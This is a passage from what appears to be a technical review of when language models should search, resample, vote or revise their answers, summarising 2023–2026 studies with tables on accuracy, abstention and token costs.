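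DRAGIN leads despite being worse than the five simple signals at judging when to search. Its AUROC for identifying questions that Llama would get wrong without searching was 0.46 on this set, slightly worse than guessing, while the simple signals scored 0.62 to 0.68. IRCoT, which uses no uncertainty signal and keeps searching until it has an answer, got 45.4 percent right. DRAGIN and IRCoT both search repeatedly, so a later query can use a name that an earlier search found.

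Simple triggers therefore seem good enough for deciding whether a single-fact question needs a search. For questions that require several facts, the system must also be able to search several times. The timing of those searches can still matter, since Guo and colleagues' learned trigger beat IRCoT with about half as many searches.

### Confidence as a trigger in commercial models

Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, tested a trigger for searching on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 in July 2026, using 500 questions from each of the same six sets. Each model gave a first answer and stated its confidence from 0 to 1. If the confidence was below a threshold, the system fetched up to five passages and the model answered again. The researchers used separate questions to choose the thresholds, which were 0.9 for Claude and 1.0 for the other two, so GPT-5.5 and Gemini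 kept their first answer only when they stated complete certainty.

The table shows averages over all three models, with F1 (overlap with the reference answer) as the measure of quality.

| Policy | F1 | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Always search | 0.467 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
| Search when confidence is low | 0.483 | 3.95 | 1,540 |
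| Search equally often, at random | 0.459 | 3.93 | 1,037, without the confidence check |

Searching only when confidence was low used 20.4 percent fewer passages than always searching but 28.2 percent more tokens, because the system had to generate a provisional answer to every question and, for most questions, then searched and generated a second answer. Searching only when unsure therefore makes sense if searches are expensive or limited in number, but not if the aim is to reduce token use.

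The stated confidence predicted which questions a search would improve (AUROC 0.628). That score is modest, but it measures how well confidence predicts the benefit of searching, not just the risk of error. Selective search was compared with always searching for each model and question set, and 15 of the 18 comparisons showed no statistically significant difference. Two favoured selective search. One favoured always searching. In that comparison, Gemini's stated confidence on Natural Questions was high enough to skip more than half of the searches, and its F1 was 0.368 with selective search and 0.415 with always searching.

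Even the small average gain may not come from choosing when to search. One of the two significant gains was for GPT-5.5 on Natural Questions, where the system searched for 98.8 percent of the questions. Skipping the search on the other six could raise the average F1 by at most 0.012, but the measured gain was 0.034. With GPT-5.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA, the system searched for every question and still scored 0.015 higher than the system that always searches. Random variation between runs or a difference in the prompts could explain this.

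The same problem affects the comparison with random searches. Selective search scored 0.024 higher on average and did better in 17 of 18 cases. But Sah and colleagues built the random version from the "always" and "never" runs, so it would lack whatever raised GPT-5.5's scores in the selective run. The true advantage is probably smaller than 0.024.

Selective search looked most useful where always searching lowered scores. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, Gemini scored 0.756 without searching, 0.742 when it always searched, and 0.765 when the system searched for only 19 percent of the questions. Claude scored 0.606 without searching, 0.599 when it always searched, and 0.635 with selective search. These gains over always searching were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

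### How much a perfect trigger could gain

A short calculation shows why selective search helps in some places and not in others. In the terms used earlier, p·r is the share of all questions where searching turns a wrong answer into a right one, and (1 − p)·d is the share where it turns a right answer into a wrong one. A perfect trigger would get every question right that the model can answer either with or without searching. Its accuracy would be

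accuracy without searching + p·r = accuracy with searching + (1 − p)·d

so its lead over the better of the two simple policies is the smaller of p·r and (1 − p)·d. If searching hardly ever spoils an answer, a system that always searches is already close to perfect. If searching hardly ever repairs one, never searching is.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) prove this result in *Know Before You Fetch* and measure both shares for two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. In some tests, each question came with a small pool of passages that usually contained the answer. In others, the system searched 3.5 million passages from Wikipedia. The system decided whether to search based on the average log-probability of the tokens in a first answer.

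The researchers compared selective search with the best simple policy, which could either use the same number of passages for every question or choose randomly between two numbers for each question. Both policies were limited to an average of two passages per question. The researchers then repeated the comparison with both policies taking the same amount of time. The table shows percentages of questions, except in the last two columns, which show percentage points.

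| Questions, model and source | Right, no search | Right, five passages | Repaired | Spoiled | Lead of selective search | Lead at equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B, pool | 54.1 | 84.1 | 33.7 | 3.7 | +1.1 | −3.0 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, pool | 23.7 | 65.9 | 44.3 | 2.1 | +0.2 | −3.3 |
| MS MARCO, 8B, pool | 14.7 | 30.8 | 18.9 | 2.8 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| TriviaQA, 8B, Wikipedia | 54.1 | 55.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | +5.1 | +4.4 |
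| Natural Questions, 8B, Wikipedia | 23.7 | 32.3 | 16.9 | 8.4 | +0.6 | −2.7 |
| TriviaQA, 32B, Wikipedia | 68.2 | 61.6 | 9.2 | 15.8 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Natural Questions, 32B, Wikipedia | 34.8 | 34.6 | 12.3 | 12.5 | +3.5 | +3.2 |

With the pools, searching turned so few right answers wrong that a perfect choice between no passages and five could gain at most 3.7 points. With the Wikipedia search, the possible gain was much larger, but the trigger achieved less than half of it. The 3.5-point lead for the 32B model shrank to 0.6 points when an answer had to match the reference exactly instead of just containing it.

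The first answer takes time even if the system then throws it away. Selective search is faster than always searching only if

share of questions skipped > time for the first answer / time to search and answer

For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with the Wikipedia search, the first answer took 107 milliseconds, and searching and answering with five passages took 201. The check therefore saves time only if the system skips more than 53 percent of the searches, and it skipped 61 percent. With the pools, it skipped 19 percent on TriviaQA and none on the other two sets, so the check took more time than it saved. The time spent on the check should matter less when a model reasons at length. Guo and colleagues put the overhead of their uncertainty score at 8 percent of the reasoning.

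The signal was more useful for deciding whether to search than for deciding how much to read. Its AUROC for predicting whether a first passage would help or harm was between 0.63 and 0.74, close to what Sah and colleagues found. For going from one passage to five, it was between 0.44 and 0.58. On two of the pools, reading two or three passages for every question beat selective search by 1.3 and 2.1 points. A developer who compares a trigger only with a system that always reads five passages could miss the option of always reading fewer.

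Selective search did best when searches were limited. When the system could retrieve only one passage for every two questions, selective search beat the best simple policy in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. A developer who pays for each search might therefore find selective search worthwhile, but in four of the settings the gain disappeared once the researchers counted the time taken to produce the first answer.

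Other results fit this account. Chen and colleagues found that searching lowered accuracy when the model's uncertainty was low, and that a better search engine gave larger gains at the same threshold. Searching also helps little when the model already has the facts it needs. In *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a model could choose to search while solving 1,319 school mathematics problems. It searched on 92 of them. Compared with a run without searching, this corrected 6 wrong answers and made 16 right answers wrong.

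### Searching for answers that don't exist

Some questions have no definite answer, and searching can make a model more likely to answer them anyway. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverSearchQA, a benchmark of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about things nobody knows yet, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. Some contain a false premise, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" Others leave out essential information, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could refer to the country or the US state. The other half of the benchmark consists of answerable questions of similar length and content.

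The paper tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, with and without a tool for searching Wikipedia. With search, the models correctly answered an average of 68.8 percent of answerable questions, up from 55.5 percent. They abstained on 47.7 percent of unanswerable questions, down from 54.7 percent. The paper reports a 24.0 percent improvement and a 12.8 percent decline, which are relative changes. The differences are 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points.

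Much of the loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which correctly abstained on 60.8 percent of the unanswerable questions without search and 27.5 percent with it. The average for the other eight models fell from 52.7 to 50.2 percent, though Kimi-K2 improved slightly. Search therefore reduced correct abstention in most of these models, but by much less than the overall average suggests.

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the questions users ask. Based on the paper's averages, searching raises the total share of correct responses as long as fewer than about two thirds of the questions are unanswerable. That calculation treats a needless refusal and a made-up answer as equally bad. If a made-up answer is much worse, as it might be in medicine, searching stops being worthwhile at a lower share of unanswerable questions.

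#### Tokens per correct response

Xie and colleagues measure cost with a figure they call Tokens Per Correctness (TPC):

TPC = total of (g + 0.25x + 500s) over all questions / number of correct responses

For each question, g is the number of tokens the model writes, x is the number of tokens it reads, including search results, and s is the number of searches. The weights reflect typical prices for models and search services. A response is correct if it gives the right answer to an answerable question or abstains on an unanswerable one.

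Suppose a model writes 200 tokens, reads 2,000 and searches twice for each question. The total per question is 200 + 500 + 1,000 = 1,700. If half the responses are correct, the TPC is 3,400.

Adding search doubled the average TPC from 382 to 765. The extra searches also produced more right answers, so the higher TPC doesn't prove they were wasteful. Varying the number of searches that OpenAI's o4-mini could make gives clearer evidence of waste. Most of the gain in right answers came with the first search, and accuracy stopped improving after about seven, but correct abstentions kept falling and the cost kept rising up to the limit of 19. A version of o4-mini built for long research tasks had a TPC of 38,900, compared with 176 for GPT-4o-mini without search.

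Poor search results also led to more searching. When the researchers replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages, the average TPC for six models rose from 733 to 2,607, while the share of correct answers fell only from 71.4 to 70.1 percent.

#### Why search discourages abstention, and what helps

This is partly because people seldom write about what nobody knows. Only 13 to 22 percent of the documents retrieved for the unanswerable questions indicated that the question had no answer. When all the relevant documents indicated this, the six models abstained 89 to 99 percent of the time. When all of them seemed to support an answer, the models abstained 16 to 20 percent of the time. Some of this difference may come from the questions, since a question may be easier to recognise as unanswerable if the search returns only documents indicating that it has no answer.

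Training is another likely cause, since the model that Tang and colleagues rewarded only for its final answer learned to search almost every time.

Xie and colleagues tried four remedies that require no training. The table shows averages for six models with search.

| Remedy | Right answers (%) | Correct abstentions (%) | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 50.2 | 733 |
| Tell the model that it may abstain | 69.9 | 60.2 | 555 |
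| Show it examples of abstaining | 69.6 | 63.4 | 584 |
| Have it first judge whether the question is answerable | 69.9 | 61.5 | 664 |
| Add documents stating that there is no answer | 70.9 | 53.8 | 736 |

Adding an instruction to the prompt raised correct abstentions by 10 points, lowered correct answers by 1.5 points and cut the cost by a quarter. That is a good result for one change to a prompt, though the models still tried to answer about 40 percent of the unanswerable questions. Adding documents helped least, and the researchers suggest that the search engine ranked the added documents too low or that the many ordinary documents outweighed them.

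### How a misleading passage silences the next trigger

A search can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) gave GPT-4o three passages with each of 100 questions about common misconceptions. The model had answered 74 correctly without passages. When all three passages were false, it no longer answered 57 percent of those 74 correctly.

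Ordinary Wikipedia passages also caused errors. GPT-4o lost 38 percent of its right answers when it was given three of them and no deliberately false ones. An automatic search had picked these passages, so some may not have addressed the question. Yigit-Sert also rated how assertive each wrong answer sounded, from 0 for hedged to 2 for definite. Wrong answers based on false passages scored 1.6 points higher than those based on ordinary passages, which must therefore have averaged below 0.4. Many of the wrong answers based on ordinary passages were probably cautious replies that failed to state the fact, while those based on false passages were firm errors. The study is small, and one person rated all the answers.

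Such errors are hard to detect because a model computes its probabilities from everything in the prompt, including the search results. Suppose a model gives the right opening year for the invented Tarrow Bridge, 1934, but with a probability of only 0.35. This is below the system's threshold of 0.4, so the system searches and finds a page that wrongly gives the year as 1943. With that page in the prompt, the model might write "1943" with a probability of 0.95. The system then finds no token below the threshold in the new sentence and accepts it. The probability now depends on how plainly the page states a year, whether or not the year is right.

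Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, measured this effect in three open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They had GPT-4.1 mini write misleading passages and sampled 15 answers to each question with and without them. They then picked out the questions that a model mostly got right without the passages and mostly got wrong with them. Uncertainty on these questions stayed low or fell in all three models, when it should have risen if the signal worked.

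Asking several times may not expose the problem either, because models given misleading passages often answered wrongly in nearly all 15 samples. But the test was harsh, because the prompt told the models to answer strictly from the sources, so they were partly following instructions. The uncertainty measure also averaged the most confident tokens in each answer, which may not include the ones that state the wrong fact.

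Verbalized confidence has a similar weakness. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave small open-weight models a passage with the right answer and then added two that contradicted it. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same, although their calibration got much worse. When the two extra passages were irrelevant instead, average confidence went up, apparently because there was more text.

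Irrelevant text can change the answers of much stronger models too. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of benchmark questions. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on each of four benchmarks, because gains on some questions largely offset losses on others. On the tenth of questions with the largest losses, its accuracy fell by 4 to 12 points, depending on the benchmark, after a correction for random variation. For GPT-5.4, the drop was 7 to 26 points.

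The models' uncertainty without the added text was related to how much their accuracy on a question changed, but not to whether it got better or worse. This complicates the case for selective search, which adds text only when the model is unsure. Those are the right questions to choose if the search finds a useful passage, but they are also the ones where irrelevant text is most likely to change the answer at random.

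### Checking again after the search

One remedy is to check uncertainty again after searching, using a separate threshold. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) does this in a system where one model grades another's answers. The grader searches if it is unsure and abstains if it is still too unsure afterwards. With Qwen3-8B, searching raised the grader's uncertainty in 14 to 29 percent of cases, depending on the question set, often because the sources disagreed or were only partly relevant. The second check can catch those cases, but not cases where a false passage lowers the uncertainty. Lin and colleagues also warn that standard uncertainty signals may not rise even when the evidence contradicts the model's answer.

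Liu's team instead trained models to judge each passage before answering. Under their rules, a model should ignore irrelevant passages and fall back on its own knowledge when passages contradict each other. Training on about 2,000 examples reduced calibration error by 10.9 percent on the kinds of questions used in training and by 8.0 percent on other kinds. The fallback rule has a drawback when the model's knowledge is out of date. If a correct new document contradicted an incorrect old one, the model would fall back on that outdated knowledge.

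Zhou and colleagues compared probes with signals based on probabilities or on the model's own check. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the best probe for each model had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79, while the best of the other signals reached 0.60 to 0.64. On TriviaQA, the probes led by at most 0.04. These question sets contain no misleading passages, so the results can't show whether a probe would detect that a false document had misled a model.

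More reasoning reduces the effect of irrelevant text but doesn't remove it. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reason step by step, the average drop on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. On the factual questions of SimpleQA, it fell only from 11.8 to 7.6. For GPT-5.4, even a little reasoning sharply reduced the drop on MMLU-Pro, but going from medium to high effort didn't reduce it further.

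## Does trying again, with the same prompt or a changed one, give a better answer?

A second attempt can help only if the model gets the question right some of the time. Even the best models are inconsistent on some easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly, and each got at least one right answer in every family. But on average they succeeded consistently, across repeated tries and variants, in only 85.8 percent of families. The best consistency score was 92.4 percent, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2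 Astra.

Part of this drop is to be expected, because four independent tries with a 97 percent chance each would all succeed only 88.5 percent of the time. The questions are also harder for models than ordinary easy questions, because Kelly's team kept only seed questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. Still, the results suggest that a system that tries again will often have a right answer among its answers.

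Developers use "resampling" to mean three things: drawing several complete answers and choosing among them, going back to a doubtful point in one answer and continuing from there, or changing the prompt before generating again.

### Voting among several answers

In majority voting, which researchers also call self-consistency, the system asks the same question several times and returns the most common answer. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of being right on each of five independent tries at a yes-or-no question. The majority is right if three, four or five tries are right, and the chance of that is

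10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

So voting raises accuracy from 60 to 68 percent. But if each try has only a 40 percent chance of being right, voting lowers accuracy to 32 percent. Voting can still help at that level when a question has many possible answers. In an arithmetic problem, for example, a right answer that comes up 40 percent of the time will usually win if the wrong answers differ from one another.

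The 68 percent figure is also correct only if the model has the same 60 percent chance on every question. In practice, a model finds some questions easy and gets others wrong nearly every time. Suppose its chance is 80 percent on half the questions and 40 percent on the rest. The average is still 60 percent, but voting raises accuracy to 94 percent on the first half and lowers it to 32 percent on the second, which gives 63 percent overall. If the model is always right on 60 percent of the questions and always wrong on the others, voting changes nothing. All the attempts come from the same model, so they share any misconceptions it learned in training.

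Voting can still help a lot. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested it with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the set of school word problems. Accuracy rose from 76.7 percent with one answer to 82.5 percent with a vote among three and 88.2 percent with a vote among nine. A more elaborate method, in which three copies of the model debated the answer, reached only 83.0 percent with nine responses. Any method that generates several responses should therefore have to beat a vote among the same number of responses.

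The gain from each extra attempt shrinks quickly. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that raising Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 68 to 82 percent on AIME 2025, a US high-school mathematics contest, took 511 extra attempts per question and about 100 million extra tokens. A system can avoid some of these attempts by stopping once the answers agree. If the first 16 attempts all give the same number, the next 496 are very unlikely to change the result.

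### DeepConf: cutting weak attempts short

Deep Think with Confidence, or DeepConf, also saves computation by abandoning attempts that look bad before they finish. At each token it takes the k most likely candidates and computes

confidence = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_k)/k

Low probabilities raise the score, so it is higher when one token has almost all the probability and very little is left for the others. In the earlier example of Scotland's capital, the peaked distribution (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) scores 3.46 and the flat one (0.25 each) scores 1.39.

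DeepConf then averages this score over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and rates each attempt by its lowest window average. An average over the whole attempt could hide a short stretch where the reasoning went wrong, and the system couldn't compute it until the attempt ended.

For each question, the system first writes 16 complete attempts and uses their scores to set a threshold. A strict version sets it at a level that only the top 10 percent of these attempts would pass, and a lenient version at a level that 90 percent would pass. The system then stops any new attempt as soon as a window's score falls below the threshold. It chooses the answer by a vote among the attempts that finish, weighted by their confidence. The process ends when one answer has 95 percent of the total weight or the system has started 512 attempts.

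The table compares this with ordinary voting among 512 attempts on AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, another mathematics contest. The figures in brackets show the change in tokens.

| Model and contest | Voting (% right) | DeepConf, lenient | DeepConf, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME | 82.3 | 81.4 (−41%) | 86.4 (−69%) |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT | 69.8 | 70.0 (−24%) | 77.6 (−64%) |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 80.1 | 80.2 (−34%) | 80.2 (−53%) |
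| Qwen3-32B, HMMT | 63.4 | 63.6 (−19%) | 64.5 (−44%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME | 97.1 | 97.0 (−56%) | 97.9 (−85%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT | 92.8 | 93.0 (−32%) | 92.0 (−76%) |

Across four contests, the strict version was more accurate than voting in 8 of 12 comparisons and less accurate in 3, each time by under one point. Some of the saving comes from stopping once the answers agree, which ordinary voting could also do without a confidence score. The contests are also small, with only 30 problems in AIME 2025. Fu's team averaged over many runs, but that can't show how well the method would do on other problems.

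The 99.9 percent score on AIME 2025 and the 84.7 percent saving in the paper's abstract come from different set-ups. GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.9 percent when the system wrote all 512 attempts in full, kept the 10 percent with the most confident endings, and took a vote among their answers. In the set-up that saved 84.7 percent, the model scored 97.9 percent.

Keeping only the most confident attempts can also lower accuracy. On HMMT, the filter that gave 99.9 percent on AIME lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 92.9 to 88.9 percent, although it raised DeepSeek-8B's from 69.6 to 83.9. When a model is confidently wrong about a problem, the filter removes the attempts that might have outvoted the wrong answer. Keeping 90 percent of the attempts was safer but improved accuracy much less.

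### Going back to a doubtful point

Starting an answer from scratch throws away any good work that came before the mistake. A system can instead keep the beginning and generate again from the place where the model became unsure. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), a study of entropy in a million tokens of written reasoning, helps explain why this could work. It reports that most tokens had very low entropy and mainly completed words, formulas or pieces of code. The few with the highest entropy usually linked one part of the reasoning to the next. A different token at one of these points can start a different line of argument.

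The method in *Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (2025) follows several candidate tokens wherever entropy is above a threshold. With a threshold of zero, it branches at every step, which amounts to the standard method of beam search. With an infinite threshold, it never branches and draws independent answers. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B got a financial analysts' exam question wrong when it always took the most likely token. With branching, it took a less likely token at the second fork, after which entropy fell and it reached the right answer.

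In *Reflective Confidence*, Zeng, Yang and Wang (2025) compared three ways to respond when a model's confidence fell below a threshold during an attempt: discarding the attempt, going back to the last sentence and generating again, or showing the model its unfinished work and asking it to find the flaw and carry on. They ran Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 with 32 attempts per problem, using half of them to set the threshold, and measured confidence with a windowed score like DeepConf's.

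| Response to low confidence | Problems right (%) | Interrupted attempts that ended right (%) | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary voting) | 70.0 | – | 16.7 |
| Discard the attempt | 73.3 | – | 15.6 |
| Go back and generate again | 76.7 | 35.4 | 16.5 |
| Reflect and continue | 83.3 | 65.8 | 18.0 |

These percentages correspond to 21, 22, 23 and 25 problems out of 30. Going back solved one more problem than discarding, which could easily be luck, and reflecting solved three more than discarding. The share of interrupted attempts that ended right is more encouraging, but it includes some that would have ended right without the interruption, so it isn't a recovery rate.

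*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports how often a related method fixes wrong answers and how often it breaks right ones. The model judges its own answer and, if it decides the answer is wrong, picks out the step it considers faulty and generates again from there. The self-check flagged 75.7 percent of wrong answers but also 25.1 percent of right ones. The method fixed 10.8 percent of all wrong answers and broke 3.9 percent of all right ones. By the break-even formula from earlier, 3.9/(10.8 + 3.9), it helps overall only when the model's first answer is wrong on more than about 27 percent of questions.

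When a model writes computer code, a system can decide whether to try again by checking the code, which is more dependable than relying on the model's own judgement. The system in *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026) checks each statement as soon as the model has written it, for example by testing the syntax or running the code so far. If a check fails, the system restarts from the line with the error. After repeated failures there, it restarts from the statement that contains the most uncertain token.

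### Changing the prompt before generating again

If a question is unclear, retrying it with the same wording may never resolve what the user meant. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a clearer question helps, using 1,832 real Google queries, more than half of them ambiguous. One was about who the female singer on "Gimme Shelter" is, which could mean Merry Clayton, who sang on the record, or Lisa Fischer, who sang it on tour. Replacing each ambiguous query with one that spelled out the intended meaning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 59.1 to 68.7 percent. Qwen3-8B's rose only from 33.1 to 33.7 percent, probably because it had learned too few of the facts. Human annotators wrote the clearer queries, whereas a real system would have to guess the meaning or ask the user.

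Better instructions can also make a second attempt unnecessary. Huang's team re-examined a writing task on which an earlier study had reported large gains from repeated revision. With that study's prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the revision prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When the team put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

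#### Showing a model its own answers

Baan's team also developed Belief-Augmented Generation (BAG), in which a system samples ten answers to a question from a model, then puts them into the model's prompt with instructions for interpreting them. The model should answer if the samples mostly agree, ask the user what they meant if the samples reflect different readings of the question, and abstain if the samples contradict each other on the facts. The system can repeat this after the user replies. In the tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user.

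The researchers tried three versions of the instructions on six models, with reasoning switched off. With the best version for each model and a second round of samples, accuracy was 18.5 percentage points higher on average than with a single direct answer. But this accuracy counts only the questions the model answered. A model that gets 40 of 100 questions right would rise to 57 percent by declining 30 that it would have got wrong, with no more right answers than before. For the Qwen models, abstaining accounted for most of the improvement.

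The models were also tested with instructions about the three options but no samples, which shows how much the samples added. Qwen3-14B scored 40.1 percent by default, 42.8 percent with instructions alone, and up to 63.8 percent with the samples. For Gemini, instructions alone raised accuracy from 59.1 to 67.4 percent, and the samples added at most another 2.4 points.

The samples did help models decide which questions to answer. When Qwen3-14B chose to answer directly, its ordinary answer would have been right 68.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.2 percent when it chose to abstain. The models were much worse at identifying why their samples disagreed. Of the questions on which they asked for clarification, 55 to 64 percent were ambiguous, compared with 52 to 55 percent of those they answered directly. Sometimes they attributed their own errors to an ambiguity that didn't exist. For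 instance, if the samples named different actors for one role, a model might ask which version of the film the user meant when there was only one.

BAG requires ten samples and one more prompt, and the second round doubles that. Asking for short answers made them up to ten times shorter with little loss of accuracy, but it often removed phrases such as "in the US" that showed how the model had interpreted the question.

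#### Rebuilding a conversation

Models often do worse when a user gives instructions piece by piece over several messages. In *ERGO*, Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025) try to detect this by tracking the average token entropy of each reply. If the average rises by more than a threshold from one reply to the next, the system asks the model to rewrite all the user's messages so far as a single prompt. A fresh copy of the model answers that prompt, and the conversation continues from there.

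Khalid's team tested five models on five tasks, including writing code, querying databases and solving school mathematics problems. GPT-4o averaged 79.2 out of 100 when one message contained all the instructions. When the instructions were spread over several messages, it averaged 51.4 without ERGO and 75.6 with it. Repeating all earlier instructions with every message raised the average only to 57.4. Across all models and tasks, the team report an average relative improvement of 56.6 percent with ERGO.

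The resets can hardly explain gains of this size. GPT-4o had one reset for about every 51 pieces of instruction, and a question had about six pieces, so at most about 12 percent of its conversations seem to have included a reset. Even if each of those resets had turned a failure into a success, its average score would have risen by about 12 points, but it rose by 24. Khalid and colleagues took the scores without ERGO from an earlier paper instead of running those conversations again, so differences between the two sets of runs may account for much of the improvement.

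A smaller experiment with Llama-3.1-8B is better evidence that entropy is a useful trigger, because it compared different ways of timing the resets. On 50 questions that involved calling software functions, resets triggered by entropy raised accuracy by 12.5 points. Resets after every fifth message raised it by 8.5 points and resets at random by 4.5, although both methods made more resets. On database questions, resets triggered by entropy raised accuracy by 40 points, compared with 26 for the fixed schedule. But the entropy trigger led to 96 resets there and the fixed schedule to only 44, so the extra resets may explain part of the difference.

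Llama did no better when any rise in entropy triggered a reset (a threshold of zero) than with a threshold of 0.03, and on some tasks it did worse. Each rewrite can lose details, and it leaves out the model's earlier replies, which the user may refer to later. Llama also had trouble rewriting large tables, and its score for writing captions fell from 13.3 to 12.3.

### Asking a model to correct itself

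A simple way to change the prompt is to show a model its answer and ask it to look for mistakes. Huang's team tested this in 2023 without giving the models any outside feedback, and accuracy mostly fell. After one round of review, GPT-4 dropped from 95.5 to 91.5 percent on GSM8K, and Llama-2 dropped from 62.0 to 43.5 percent. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8 to 38.1 percent on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test in which the wrong options often look plausible. Rewording the review request didn't raise GPT-4-Turbo or Llama-2 above their original scores.

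Some earlier studies found improvements because they used the answer key to stop revising once an answer was right. When Huang's team did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent. Stopping at the right answer sets the disruption rate to zero, like the perfect critic described earlier, but a system with the answer key wouldn't need the model.

Newer models do better, especially on tasks where they can check an answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them. The table shows how often revision corrected a wrong answer and how often it spoiled a right one, as percentages of all questions. In the SAT problems, the model has to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) consists of expert-level questions. The table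 includes only the multiple-choice questions from these two.

| Model | SAT, repaired / spoiled | BBEH, repaired / spoiled | HLE, repaired / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 / 2.1 | 8.5 / 9.8 | 9.0 / 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 12.8 / 13.3 | 11.0 / 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 7.0 / 3.3 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 / 0.4 | 15.5 / 9.8 | 15.5 / 8.5 |
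| Gemini Pro (3 for SAT and BBEH, 2.5 for HLE) | 3.0 / 0.0 | 4.0 / 2.9 | 10.6 / 9.3 |

Finding values that satisfy a long formula is hard, but checking a proposed set is easy, so the models rarely replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Checking an answer to an expert-level question can be as hard as answering it. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11 percent of the HLE questions right at first. After revising, it kept only 2.5 percent but got another 11 percent right that it had first missed. This looks more like guessing again than correcting errors. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with a vote among the same number of answers, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation.

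Asking an open-weight model to revise its answer lowers accuracy nearly as often as it raises it. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 of these models on up to three tasks each, and revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 model-task combinations. This was most common on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where 20 of 28 models got worse. Zhang also tried five versions of the revision request on 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy on BoolQ. A neutral request did the least harm, and pressing the model harder to change its answer changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

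#### When revision only repairs the format

Some apparent corrections may have nothing to do with reasoning. Grading software has to find the final answer in the model's text, and marks the response wrong if it can't. A model might work out the right number but run out of tokens before stating it, then state it when asked to revise. The score goes up although the model's conclusion hasn't changed.

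In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separate the effects of format and content by splitting each change in accuracy into three parts: changes where the software could read both answers, gains where it could read only the revision, and losses where it could read only the first answer. On 12 combinations of model and task with a fair number of unreadable answers, changes in format outweighed changes in content. In five tests with two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, revision raised accuracy by up to 27.5 points, but none of the net gain came from cases where both answers were readable.

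They then checked whether the format was the cause by taking the reasoning the models had already written and forcing each model to state an answer in a readable form. Across 14 combinations, this removed a median of 71 percent of the gap between the total change in accuracy and the change in content. A noticeable gap remained in the two cases with the largest effects, so format doesn't fully explain the gap.

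The same problem may affect the largest gain that Zhang found on GSM8K. Revision raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 17.4 to 43.0 percent, correcting 381 wrong answers and making 44 right ones wrong. But Khalid and colleagues list 62.6 percent for the same model on GSM8K without revision, so Zhang's low first score suggests that many of the first answers were cut short or unreadable.

### Can a trigger limit the damage?

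The obvious reply to these results is that a system should revise only the answers with a high uncertainty signal. For this to work, the trigger has to meet a condition that follows from the formula for repaired and spoiled answers:

share of wrong answers flagged / share of right answers flagged > answers spoiled / answers repaired

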